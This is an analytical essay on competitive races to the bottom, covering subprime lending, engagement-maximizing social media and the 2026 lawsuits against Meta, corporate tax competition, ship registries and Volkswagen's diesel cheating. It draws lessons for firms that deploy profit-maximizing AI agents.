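Government rescues also protected some lenders from losses. When Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008, the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy it, and all its lenders were repaid. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the government later committed more than $180 billion to save AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed mortgage securities. Lehman's creditors were not rescued and lost heavily. An investor who expects a rescue will lend to a risky bank at a lower interest rate, which makes the risk more profitable for the bank's owners. This incentive remains even though the government eventually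 recovered most of the rescue money.

People who had no part in the decisions bore the heaviest losses. The crisis left 26 million Americans unemployed or underemployed, led to four million foreclosures and erased $11 trillion of household wealth, according to the American Library Association's summary of *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*. A family that had borrowed carefully could lose its home because a parent lost a job, or the home could lose value because the neighbours defaulted.

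Cautious banks also helped pay for the bank failures of 2008 and 2009. American banks fund an insurance scheme that repays depositors when a bank fails, and those failures drained it. In 2009 the scheme charged every insured bank a special levy and collected three years of premiums in advance, whether or not the bank had made subprime loans. Banks that had kept to strict standards had already given up profit during the boom, although some of them gained customers from the banks that failed.

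### From mortgages to AI agents

The subprime lenders' losses came late and all at once, and the same could happen to companies whose agents run on the same few AI models. Suppose 100 firms use maximizing agents, and each has a 10% chance a year of a ruinous failure. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail in the first year and the others can learn from them. If a single flaw in a shared model would ruin all 100 at once, there is a 59% chance that none fails for five years. In that case, restrained firms would lose business for five years to competitors with perfect safety records.

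Managers of AI companies are also compared with their rivals at short intervals, as Prince was. A company that limits its agents will show lower earnings long before anyone can tell whether the limits were worth it. The lenders that withstood this pressure were large and diversified, like Wells Fargo, or had a government behind them, like the FHA. If AI is similar, a small firm with one product would be the first to stop limiting its agents, even if its managers sincerely believed in the limits.

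Richard Bitner, who had owned a subprime lending company, told the commission that splitting up the mortgage process gave each participant "plausible deniability". According to Bitner's testimony (2010), brokers blamed the lender for bad loans, lenders said they had only followed the investors' guidelines, and investors claimed legal protection from what lenders and brokers had done. A deployer could likewise blame its AI agent's conduct on the model's developer, and the developer could point to the deployer's instructions.

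Debt made the mortgage crisis much worse than a similar mistake would be in most businesses. The manufacturer in the earlier examples does not borrow $29 for each dollar of its own to run a purchasing agent, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would hurt it but not bankrupt it. Its creditors are also less likely to demand all their money on the same day. It lacks the deposit insurance that let WaMu keep borrowing cheaply while taking more risk, so banks and investors have more reason to ask what its agent is doing. An error by the agent would therefore usually have to be much larger, relative to the company, to cause a collapse.

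Mortgage lenders were also all betting on house prices. Purchasing agents in different industries deal with different suppliers, so an agent buying valves and one buying flour need not make mistakes at the same time. The mortgage market is a better guide to cases where many agents trade in one market, rely on one supplier or share one model. In those cases, as in mortgage lending in 2005, a defector's good results could depend on other defectors continuing to defect.

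## Has backlash weakened platforms that maximize engagement?

Most of the boldest subprime lenders failed within a few years. Social media companies have competed for attention at least as hard since the early 2010s, and the largest are still growing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $201 billion in 2025 and is on course for about $256 billion in 2026, even though juries, American states and the European Commission have acted against it.

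### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show each person, and in what order. For every candidate post, it predicts how likely the person is to click, reply, watch to the end and so on. It multiplies each probability p by a weight w that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

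Twitter published some of its weights in 2023. A like counted for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5. With invented probabilities for two posts, those weights give:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0.5% | 0.17 |
| A political insult | 5% | 3% | 0.43 |

The insult ranks first, although four times as many people would like the photo. Twitter also gave negative feedback, such as muting the author, a weight of −74. The insult would rank below the photo if more than about 0.35% of viewers reacted that way, but most people who dislike a post scroll past it.

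Engagement is only a proxy for what users want, because people reply to things that infuriate them as well as things they enjoy. It is also only a proxy for the company's long-term profit. Users who spend more time in the app see more advertisements, but they may eventually leave if they feel worse afterwards. A recommender is much narrower than an AI agent because it only picks posts, but it resembles a maximizing agent in that no amount of engagement counts as enough.

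### Better proxies and copied formats

YouTube used to recommend the videos that people were most likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. People can watch something for an hour and regret it, so YouTube later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It trained a model to predict the ratings of people who hadn't answered, and used these predictions in its recommendations.

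Facebook changed its target in 2018 to "meaningful social interactions", which favoured conversations between friends over passive viewing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that showing fewer viral videos had already cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per user. But comments counted for much more than likes under the new system, and angry posts attract comments. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Facebook's own researchers had found the change rewarded outrage. Zuckerberg had resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement.

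These companies were replacing one proxy with another, usually a better one. They were not choosing a level at which to stop.

TikTok then showed that a full-screen feed of short videos, mostly from strangers, could hold attention better than posts from friends. Meta's Instagram launched its copy, Reels, in 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts the same year. In February 2022 Meta reported that Facebook had lost daily users for the first time and pointed to competition from TikTok. Its shares fell 26% in a day, erasing more than $230 billion of market value, although Apple's new iPhone privacy rules were also hurting its advertising. Reels initially earned less per minute than the posts it displaced, but Meta promoted it anyway, and by late 2025 it was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $50 billion.

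This fits the tipping model, since the pressure on Meta to follow TikTok grew as TikTok took up more of Meta users' time. But Meta and YouTube were already maximizing engagement before TikTok arrived, so they had no restraint to give up when they copied its more effective method.

### What Twitter's users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. For each of about 800 users in February 2023, they compared the tweets the algorithm had put at the top of the timeline with the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user how the tweets made them feel and whether they wanted to see such tweets.

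Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest political tweets. The share that attacked the other political side was 46%, compared with 38%. Users said the hostile tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, which is another imperfect proxy. This ranking showed people less angry and partisan material, but it may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

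The audit is good evidence that the proxy fails users, but it doesn't show whether the proxy fails the company. If an angry tweet keeps someone in the app for another five minutes, the company can show more advertisements, and the user's bad mood doesn't appear in its accounts. Similarly, the experiment with trained language models in *Moloch's Bargain* didn't penalize the writer for disinformation. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said it should maximize "unregretted user-seconds". That would be a better target if regret could be measured reliably.

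### The notification experiment

Sometimes a company loses by pushing users too hard. Facebook sends notifications to bring people back to the app, and its ranking software predicts, among other things, how likely someone is to open the app after receiving one, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*. When Facebook sent a group of users only a few notifications, they were more satisfied but at first used Facebook less.

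*Analytics at Meta* (exde601e, 2023) quotes Facebook's account of a test in which the company interrupted a group of users less often. The group's use of Facebook fell at first, but the company kept the test running for a year, and use recovered "little by little" until it was higher than before. Facebook's analysts concluded that fewer interruptions had led people to open the app more often of their own accord.

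A firm could easily miss this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that sending fewer notifications immediately cuts use by 4%, and that use then recovers by half a percentage point a month. It returns to normal after eight months and is 2% higher after a year. A four-week test would show a clear loss. After a full year, the extra use in the last four months would make up for only a quarter of the use lost in the first eight. If use stayed 2% higher, the company would break even after 18 months. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's figures would therefore do better not to cut notifications.

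Instagram avoided most of the early loss. Its older model sent notifications to the people most likely to click on them, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. The engineers built a model that estimated how much difference each notification would make and sent only the useful ones. Meta (2022) reported that the number of notifications dropped substantially and engagement did not decline.

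### When did companies hold back?

In both notification cases, the company did less of something annoying and lost no engagement in the end. Facebook similarly cut the weight of its "angry" reaction to zero in 2020, after once counting it five times as much as a like. The Washington Post later reported that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before.

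Meta was less willing to show restraint when doing so reduced use. According to techyes' *Getting people to share more with their friends isn’t always worthwhile*, evidence in a US antitrust trial against Meta described an experiment that led people to share more of their own posts. Time spent in the app and the number of times a day people opened it both fell, and a government lawyer argued that this would be bad for advertising. The source is an anonymous repost of courtroom coverage, so its details deserve some caution. But Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, gave similar evidence under oath in August 2026, as Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. He testified that the company consistently put profit before safety, focused on how often and how long people used its products, and earns nothing from people who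 put its apps down. Meta denies the states' allegations and points to the safety features it has added for teenagers.

Facebook's decision in late 2017 to show fewer viral videos is the main exception, since it measurably reduced the time people spent on the site. Zuckerberg described the change as good for the business in the long run, so he may have expected to get that time back. Overall, the record suggests that these companies moderate their algorithms when they find they have gone past the most profitable point. The manufacturer with the purchasing agent would moderate its agent for the same reason, and would still be a defector at the most profitable setting.

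### Did advertisers or users leave?

Advertisers pay for most of social media, so in principle they could punish a platform quickly. In July 2020, more than a thousand of them boycotted Facebook over hate speech. Facebook's revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier, partly because millions of small advertisers depended on it for customers.

Twitter fared much worse. In July 2023 Musk said its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. After he dismissed many of its moderators, advertisers worried more about appearing next to offensive posts than about how Twitter ranked tweets. Twitter was already the weakest of the large platforms, and advertisers could leave easily because it was a small part of their budgets.

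Users show little sign of leaving Meta. Its apps had 3.58 billion daily users in December 2025, 3.56 billion in March 2026 and 3.64 billion in September 2026. Meta (2026) blamed the March dip on internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia.

Meta is also earning more from each user. In the second quarter of 2026, it showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, according to Meta (2026). Daily users grew by only 3%, so the average user saw about 11% more ads. Sharma and Kyal (2026), in *Meta postQ*, credit AI with improving engagement and ad targeting.

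### American courts

The main legal threat comes from the United States, where thousands of young people, school districts and local governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. They allege that the companies designed features such as autoplay and endless feeds to make children use their platforms compulsively. In the first case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million from Meta and YouTube in March 2026. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

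Since then the companies have mostly avoided verdicts. The next two teenagers due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and all the companies settled with the first school district. In October, Meta settled with two more teenagers just before and during jury selection, leaving only Snap to face the jury, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

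The largest settlement came in August, a week into a trial brought by four states and a day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified. Meta agreed to pay nearly every state and US territory. It guaranteed $12.1 billion and will pay another $5.3 billion only if its rivals sign on, according to *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026). Published totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion, and the higher figure includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

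Meta admitted no wrongdoing but accepted limits on how its apps treat teenagers. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift, they no longer see like counts, and they can choose a feed that isn't personalized, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The apps will also block teenagers at night by default and mute notifications during school hours. The daily limit is a stopping point like the ones that make an agent limited-ambition, but it applies only to minors, so Meta can keep maximizing adults' engagement.

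New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and won two cases of its own. In one, a judge found that Meta had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people and ordered it to pay $567 million. In the other, a judge ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion for deceiving users over privacy, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). This privacy case is sometimes grouped with the addiction lawsuits. The jury had counted almost 44 million violations at up to $5,000 each, for a total of up to $219 billion, which the judge reduced. The amount owed grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, according to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. Meta says it will appeal both orders.

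### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission issued preliminary findings in February 2026 that TikTok's endless feed could put users into "autopilot mode". In July it reached a similar conclusion about Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026). In November it issued findings on how TikTok's algorithm chooses videos and told the company to change its For You feed. *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026) reports that TikTok called those findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

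All three sets of findings are preliminary, so the companies can contest them or offer changes before the Commission decides on a fine. The case directly concerns the pursuit of engagement, because the Commission treats addictive design as a risk regardless of what the videos contain.

Britain's Online Safety Act mostly regulates content. Since July 2025 it has required platforms to keep harmful material, such as posts that encourage self-harm, out of children's feeds. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which would be about $20 billion for Meta. Ofcom's first fine under the Act was £20,000, against the message board 4chan.

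Australia went furthest in restricting access. Since December 10, 2025, the largest platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. By mid-January they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. The maximum fine of A$49.5 million is less than Meta earns in two hours, so the rule works mainly by taking away users. The ban applies to every large platform, so a company that complies doesn't lose its young users to a competitor that can keep them.

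### Penalties beside revenue

| Company | Revenue | Users | Known penalties and settlements, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $201bn in 2025, $182bn in the first nine months of 2026 | 3.64bn a day | $12.1bn guaranteed to states, $5.3bn conditional, $25.6bn under appeal in New Mexico |
| YouTube | More than $60bn in 2025 | More than 2bn a month | Part of a $6m verdict, undisclosed settlements |
| TikTok | Owner ByteDance aimed for $186bn in 2025 | More than 1bn a month | $116m to Alabama, $184m conditional, undisclosed settlements |

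The ByteDance figure is a reported target, and it includes the company's Chinese apps. Other cases, such as fines for breaching European privacy law, would add to the totals.

If Meta had to pay everything except the conditional amount, it would owe about $38 billion, or 10% of its revenue since the start of 2025. The privacy judgment makes up two-thirds of that total. The sums that concern young users come to less than $13 billion, or 3.3% of the same revenue.

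Meta will also pay the states over ten years. Equal payments would be $1.21 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. At 5% interest, the ten payments are worth about $9.3 billion today. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta kept 40% of its revenue as operating profit. At that margin, $3 billion of extra revenue a year would cover the payments. Maximizing engagement would therefore still be profitable after the settlement if it raised Meta's revenue by more than about 1.5%.

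### Have the platforms absorbed the cost?

Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 support the view that backlash has weakened platforms that maximize engagement. Revenue rose 26%, but operating profit fell 37%, to $13.0 billion, because Meta took a $9.9 billion charge for the settlement, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without the charge, operating profit would have risen 11%. The whole guaranteed settlement is less than a tenth of the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta plans to spend on data centres and other investments in 2026.

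Investors were calm too. New Mexico's lawyers had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price fell. After the $25 billion judgment, the shares rose 2%, as Schuettler notes. That added about $36 billion to the value of a $1.8 trillion company, more than the judgment. Investors may have feared a larger award or expected Meta to win its appeal. They may also have been waiting for the quarterly results due that evening. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that the shares rose as much as 7% after those results. Still, losing users to TikTok cost Meta's shareholders far more in one day in early 2022 than any court has.

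The opposite view is that the penalties have only begun. Facebook's previous record penalty was $5 billion in 2019, also over privacy, and the New Mexico judgment is five times as large. Thousands of personal injury cases are pending. If 5,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $30 billion, though the companies would share it and most plaintiffs would probably settle for less or lose. The Commission's fines could add up to $12 billion. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, has warned investors of further legal and regulatory risks, including youth trials.

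*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many people call the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. It quotes James Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, as saying the settlement proves "the prospect of paying real money works". Others doubt that much will change. The product changes may eventually matter more than the payments, since teenagers who spend less time on Instagram might use it less as adults. That effect would take years to show up in Meta's revenue, so the strong results of 2026 are not evidence against it.

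The financial evidence so far clearly favours the first view. Backlash has changed how Meta treats minors, but there is no sign yet that it has weakened the company. A dominant company can make such changes for a long time without being weakened, because it can afford to give up some profit from one group of users.

The delay has also helped Meta. Newspapers reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, and the states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026. Meta's yearly revenue grew by 70% between 2021 and 2025. The privacy judgment took longer still. It equals 12% of Meta's revenue in 2025, but would have equalled about 90% of Facebook's revenue in 2016, when political campaigns were using the data Cambridge Analytica had harvested.

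### Paying for rivals to follow

Meta held back $5.3 billion of its settlement, which the states will receive only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar safety features and together pay the same amount, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that when teenagers are restricted on one app, "they simply move to another". This is partly right, since people whom researchers pay to spend less time on Facebook and Instagram spend some of that time on other apps and some offline.

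The clause is meant to solve the problem a restrained firm faces when its competitors keep maximizing. Meta may think it will lose a lot if it alone has limits, in which case paying $5.3 billion to bind its two main rivals could be good value. Or it may expect the rivals to refuse, so that the clause saves it money and makes them look bad. The offer doesn't show which of these Meta expects.

Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama, making similar-looking concessions, sometimes in identical words. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok too, which gives it a reason to recommend the deal even if the terms are weak. The limits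 are spreading to rivals, as a restraint norm would require, but the companies are helping to decide how strict those limits are.

### How AI agents differ

Meta can annoy its users without losing many of them because a person who leaves Instagram leaves friends behind. A manufacturer that replaces its AI purchasing agent may have to connect the new agent to its systems and transfer its records, but the new agent is just as useful even if other manufacturers have chosen a different one. OpenAI lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic in less than eight months, and nothing comparable has happened to Meta. Customers can therefore leave a developer of harmful or unreliable agents more easily than users can leave a social network.

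Business customers can also measure what they are paying for. The manufacturer can compare its invoices, defects and late deliveries before and after it deploys an agent, whereas few people can say whether an hour of videos left them better off. But advertisers are business customers too, and they carefully measure the sales that Meta brings them. Those measurements helped make Meta rich but didn't benefit the teenagers watching the advertisements. The manufacturer's suppliers are in a similar position, because the agent affects them but the manufacturer pays for it and judges the results.

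Suppliers are also less likely than children to win public sympathy or to have evidence. The cases against Meta relied heavily on former employees and internal research. An agent's instructions and messages can be stored, so they may provide a more complete record, but only if the deployer keeps them and a court can get them.

The notification experiment should apply to AI agents better than most of this history, because it measured how restraint affected the company itself. A manufacturer with 400 suppliers could tell its agent to stop at a 5% saving with half of them, chosen at random, and to cut costs as far as possible with the rest. After two years, it could compare prices, defects, late deliveries and bankruptcies in the two groups. If the manufacturer made more profit from the suppliers under less pressure, it would have a selfish reason for restraint; otherwise, it would know how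 much restraint was costing.

Consumer chatbots are the AI products most like social media. A company that earns advertising money from a chatbot has the same reason as Instagram to keep people using it, and users can't easily judge whether a long conversation did them any good. They may also hesitate to switch if the chatbot remembers years of their conversations. The history of social media suggests that a chatbot company could maximize engagement for a decade before it faced a large penalty, and could then afford to pay it.

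## What happened to defectors in other races to the bottom?

The boldest firms fared so differently in subprime lending and social media that it's unclear from those two cases which outcome is more common. There are four other races to compare. In three of them, governments competed to attract business, and in the fourth, the carmaker Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

| Case | What defectors gained | How long it lasted | Did others follow? | What limited it |
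|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax cuts | Revenue and investment from foreign companies | About four decades | Most countries did | A 15% minimum tax since 2024, though rates had already stopped falling |
| Weaker pollution rules | Factories, in theory | No clear race | Rarely | Moving is expensive, and some large markets are strict |
| Open ship registries | Fees from foreign shipowners | Since the 1920s, and continuing | Most of the world's fleet now sails under a foreign flag | Port inspections, but only on safety and working conditions |
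| Diesel cheating | Cheaper cars that passed the test | Six years in the US | Most rivals' diesels also polluted too much | Road tests and American penalties |

### Taxes on companies

The average headline tax rate on company profits fell from 40.18% in 1980 to 23.58% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared 145 countries and territories and found that 114 had a lower rate in 2025 than in 2000, while 16 had a higher one.

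Small countries gain most from undercutting the others. Suppose a country cuts its corporate tax rate from 30% to 12.5%. To collect as much tax as before, it needs 2.4 times as much taxable profit. If its companies earn €10 billion, it has to attract another €14 billion, which a few large multinationals could bring. A country whose companies earn €1,000 billion would have to attract another €1,400 billion.

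Ireland, which has had a 12.5% corporation tax rate since 2003, is probably the best-known winner. The tax raised €32.9 billion in 2025, or 31% of the country's tax revenue, according to the Government of Ireland's *Tax revenues robust in 2025 and sustained investment in public services*. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, warns that a change in American policy could lead the largest taxpayers to move, and wants the government to save more of the revenue.

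Some of these gains came directly from other countries. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimate in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals shift 36% of their profits to tax havens. In their 2018 draft, they calculated that profits in the havens would fall by 60% if every country had the same effective tax rate. The Tax Foundation objects that the study treats ordinary competition between developed countries as tax evasion.

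Economists also disagree about whether the fall in corporate tax rates was a race. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that governments responded to one another's tax rates, but only where investors could freely move money across borders. This competition grew as countries lifted capital controls, and it explained almost all of the fall.

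*Tax Competition among U.S. States* (Chirinko and Wilson, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion from data on 48 states between 1965 and 2006. When other states raised their taxes on capital, a state tended to lower its own, possibly because investment flowed in from the higher-tax states and residents took part of the windfall as a tax cut. Chirinko and Wilson attribute the general decline in these taxes to changes that affected every state at once, such as national economic conditions and new technology. Their data also seemed to show a race until they allowed for delayed responses and for differences in how states react to the same national shock.

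Heimberger (2021), in *Corporate tax competition*, combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and found that competition affects tax rates, though the results depend heavily on the method. An earlier review by Costa-Font, De-Albuquerque and Doucouliagos (2014) found that tax competition had not grown over time. Competition probably contributed to the fall in rates, but nobody has established how much.

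The same problem would arise with AI agents. If many manufacturers removed the limits from their purchasing agents in the same year, they might be copying a defector or all responding to a cheaper and better model. Stopping the first defector would help only if the others were copying it.

### How the minimum tax changed the incentive

Since 2024, countries have been able to apply a 15% minimum tax to multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million. Suppose a German company books €100 million of profit in Guernsey, a Channel island that charges it nothing. Leaving aside some exemptions, Germany can now collect the missing €15 million. Guernsey's zero rate no longer saves the company anything, so Guernsey may as well collect the €15 million itself.

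Many of the countries that had undercut the others therefore adopted the minimum. The Tax Foundation reports that by 2025, nine of the 18 countries with rates below 15% had done so, and so had six of the 15 countries and territories with no general corporate tax. Saudi Arabia will introduce its version in January 2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia announces new tax to begin on January 1, 2027* (2026).

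Tax havens have so far benefited from the global minimum tax. Speck quotes Guernsey's treasury chief as saying that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax (*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Ireland expects the tax to raise €5 billion next year (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026).

More than 60 countries and territories have implemented the rules. The OECD estimates that they raised €79 billion to €109 billion in the first year (Thomas, Reuters, July 2026). The OECD (2026) compared companies just above the revenue threshold with companies just below it. Those above paid higher effective tax rates, but the OECD found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment.

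Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, replies that the tax raised only about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023, and that one year is too short to reveal lost investment. Michel also argues that countries could have acted alone, because the largest increases came from rules that let a country tax its own multinationals' foreign profits. But a country that did this alone would burden its own companies but not their foreign rivals, which is the usual problem with one-sided restraint.

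The minimum tax has survived without the United States, its most powerful supporter. President Trump withdrew the country from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies. A year later, 147 countries and territories accepted a compromise, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. From 2026, American multinationals are exempt from two of the three main rules, but they still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders (EY, 2026). An American company therefore still pays 15% in Ireland, but only the separate American minimum applies to profits it books in the Cayman Islands, which had no domestic minimum tax in 2025.

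The minimum tax was not the only reason the decline ended. The average rate in the OECD data fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019, and then barely moved, reaching 21.2% in 2025. Countries agreed on the minimum in 2021 and began to apply it in 2024. Some governments may have held back because they expected it, but others may have decided that further cuts weren't worth the lost revenue. Governments may also still compete for investment by offering tax credits, since the rules allow some of them.

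### The pollution race that mostly didn't happen

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on environmental protection, labour, corporate governance and finance, and concluded that regulatory races to the bottom are rare. Pollution seems a particularly likely subject for such a race, because a state that relaxes its rules gets the factory and the jobs, while the wind carries some of the smoke to its neighbours. But a race requires companies to move in response to differences in regulation and governments to write their rules to attract or keep those companies, and the two seldom happen together.

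A company might stay in a strict state even if moving would reduce its pollution control costs. Suppose a factory spends $2 million a year on pollution control and could halve that by moving to a laxer state. If the move costs $30 million, it would take 30 years to pay for itself. Differences in wages, transport or the supply of skilled workers could easily matter more than the $1 million saved each year.

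The legal scholar Peter Swire accepts that critics of the race-to-the-bottom theory have made strong points, but still expects serious failures if the American government repeals its national minimum standards. If he is right, researchers see little racing partly because states can't go below those standards. Weak evidence for a race under national minimums doesn't show what would happen without them.

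Competition can even push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and it was too large a market for carmakers to abandon. Carmakers that had developed cleaner cars for California had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and those rules could give them an advantage over rivals without such cars.

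Whether a company extends the strict standard to all its products depends on whether that costs less than making two versions. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 150,000 of them in a strict market. Developing and producing a separate, dirtier version for the other markets would cost $120 million a year. If the cleaner exhaust system adds $100 to the cost of each car, fitting it to the other 850,000 cars costs $85 million, so the carmaker sells the clean version everywhere. If the system adds $500, fitting it to those cars would cost $425 million, so the carmaker makes two versions.

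The effect is also stronger for products than for production methods. California can test the exhaust of every car model sold there, but its inspectors can't tell from a car how much the factory polluted a river in another country.

### Ships that choose their regulator

Every merchant ship has to register with a country, fly its flag and follow its rules on safety and crews. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships, and often lets their owners pay lower taxes and hire cheaper crews. Panama began attracting American shipowners in the 1920s, and Liberia opened its registry in 1948. Almost 73% of the world's fleet now flies the flag of a country other than its owner's, according to United Nations figures in the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience*. Panama, the Marshall Islands and Liberia have the largest registries. Many registries are private companies that operate from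 outside the country whose flag they sell.

A registry earns fees from each ship it registers, while an oil spill from one of those ships can pollute another country's beaches, so the registry has a reason to be lenient. But ships have to call at ports, and the governments that run the ports don't depend on the registry's fees. European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships, and other regions followed. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. They also record how often each flag's ships fail, and inspect ships more often if their flag has a poor record.

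Suppose registering a ship under a lax flag saves its owner $100,000 a year, and a ten-day detention costs $20,000 a day in lost earnings. The flag is worth having unless it raises the yearly chance of detention by more than 50 percentage points. But European ports can also ban a ship after repeated detentions. If a ban would cost the owner $5 million, raising the yearly chance of a ban by just over 2 percentage points makes the flag a bad choice.

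Frequent inspections also burden well-run ships that fly the same flag, which gives their owners a reason to switch registries. To keep those owners, a registry has to remove its worst ships. A penalty that falls on a whole group usually weakens each member's incentive for restraint, but here the registry can expel the ships that cause the penalty.

Many open registries now have good records. The International Chamber of Shipping (2025) notes that they feature prominently on the "white lists" of the European and Asian inspection systems and on the US Coast Guard's list of high-quality flags. The Chamber represents shipowners and was defending open registries to an American regulator, but anyone can check its claim against the lists.

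Inspectors still miss many dangerous ships. TradeWinds, a shipping news service, reports on research showing that over 70% of ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port inspection that year, though some may have passed an inspection the year before. The researchers think better predictions of risk could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

So port inspections limited the race to the bottom on safety without ending open registration. Owners still use foreign flags to save tax, which port inspectors don't check. Lloyd's List suggests that governments worried about security might do more against weak flags than decades of trade union campaigning did, perhaps by inspecting their ships to the point of harassment.

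### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, and cleaning the exhaust properly costs money. Volkswagen installed software that detected official emissions tests and reduced a car's emissions only during them. The ICCT, a research group, exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' exhaust as they drove on ordinary roads. There, Volkswagen's Jetta and Passat models emitted up to 35 times the legal limit, according to the ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate*.

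Volkswagen sold about 11 million of these cars, including about 590,000 in the United States from 2009, according to Jezebel's *Analysis of ‘DieselGate’ Impacts in the UK and EU Puts Some Numbers*. French prosecutors cite an experts' report that described the cheating as a "cost-benefit" strategy that management had approved, according to Fortune (2025). Volkswagen contests the prosecutors' accusation of aggravated fraud.

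According to heise's *Ten years of the diesel scandal*, a journalist reported the ICCT's findings in a German newspaper eleven months before the scandal, but the public showed little interest. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking the law and threatened an $18 billion fine. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned within days.

Fines, legal fees and recalls cost Volkswagen €32 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Volkswagen EVs Outsell Tesla in Europe a Decade After Dieselgate* (2025). That is about €2,900 for each car with the emissions-cheating software. If cheating had earned, say, an extra €600 per car, it would have been profitable on average only if the chance of incurring those costs was below 21%. The company survived, and by 2025 it was selling more electric cars in Europe than Tesla.

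Only about 5% of the cars were in the United States, but the criminal penalty there was $2.8 billion and the civil penalty was $1.5 billion. Together they come to about $7,300 for each car in the country, not counting the cost of repairing the cars or buying them back. A strict country doesn't have to be a company's main market if it can impose penalties far larger than the company's profits there.

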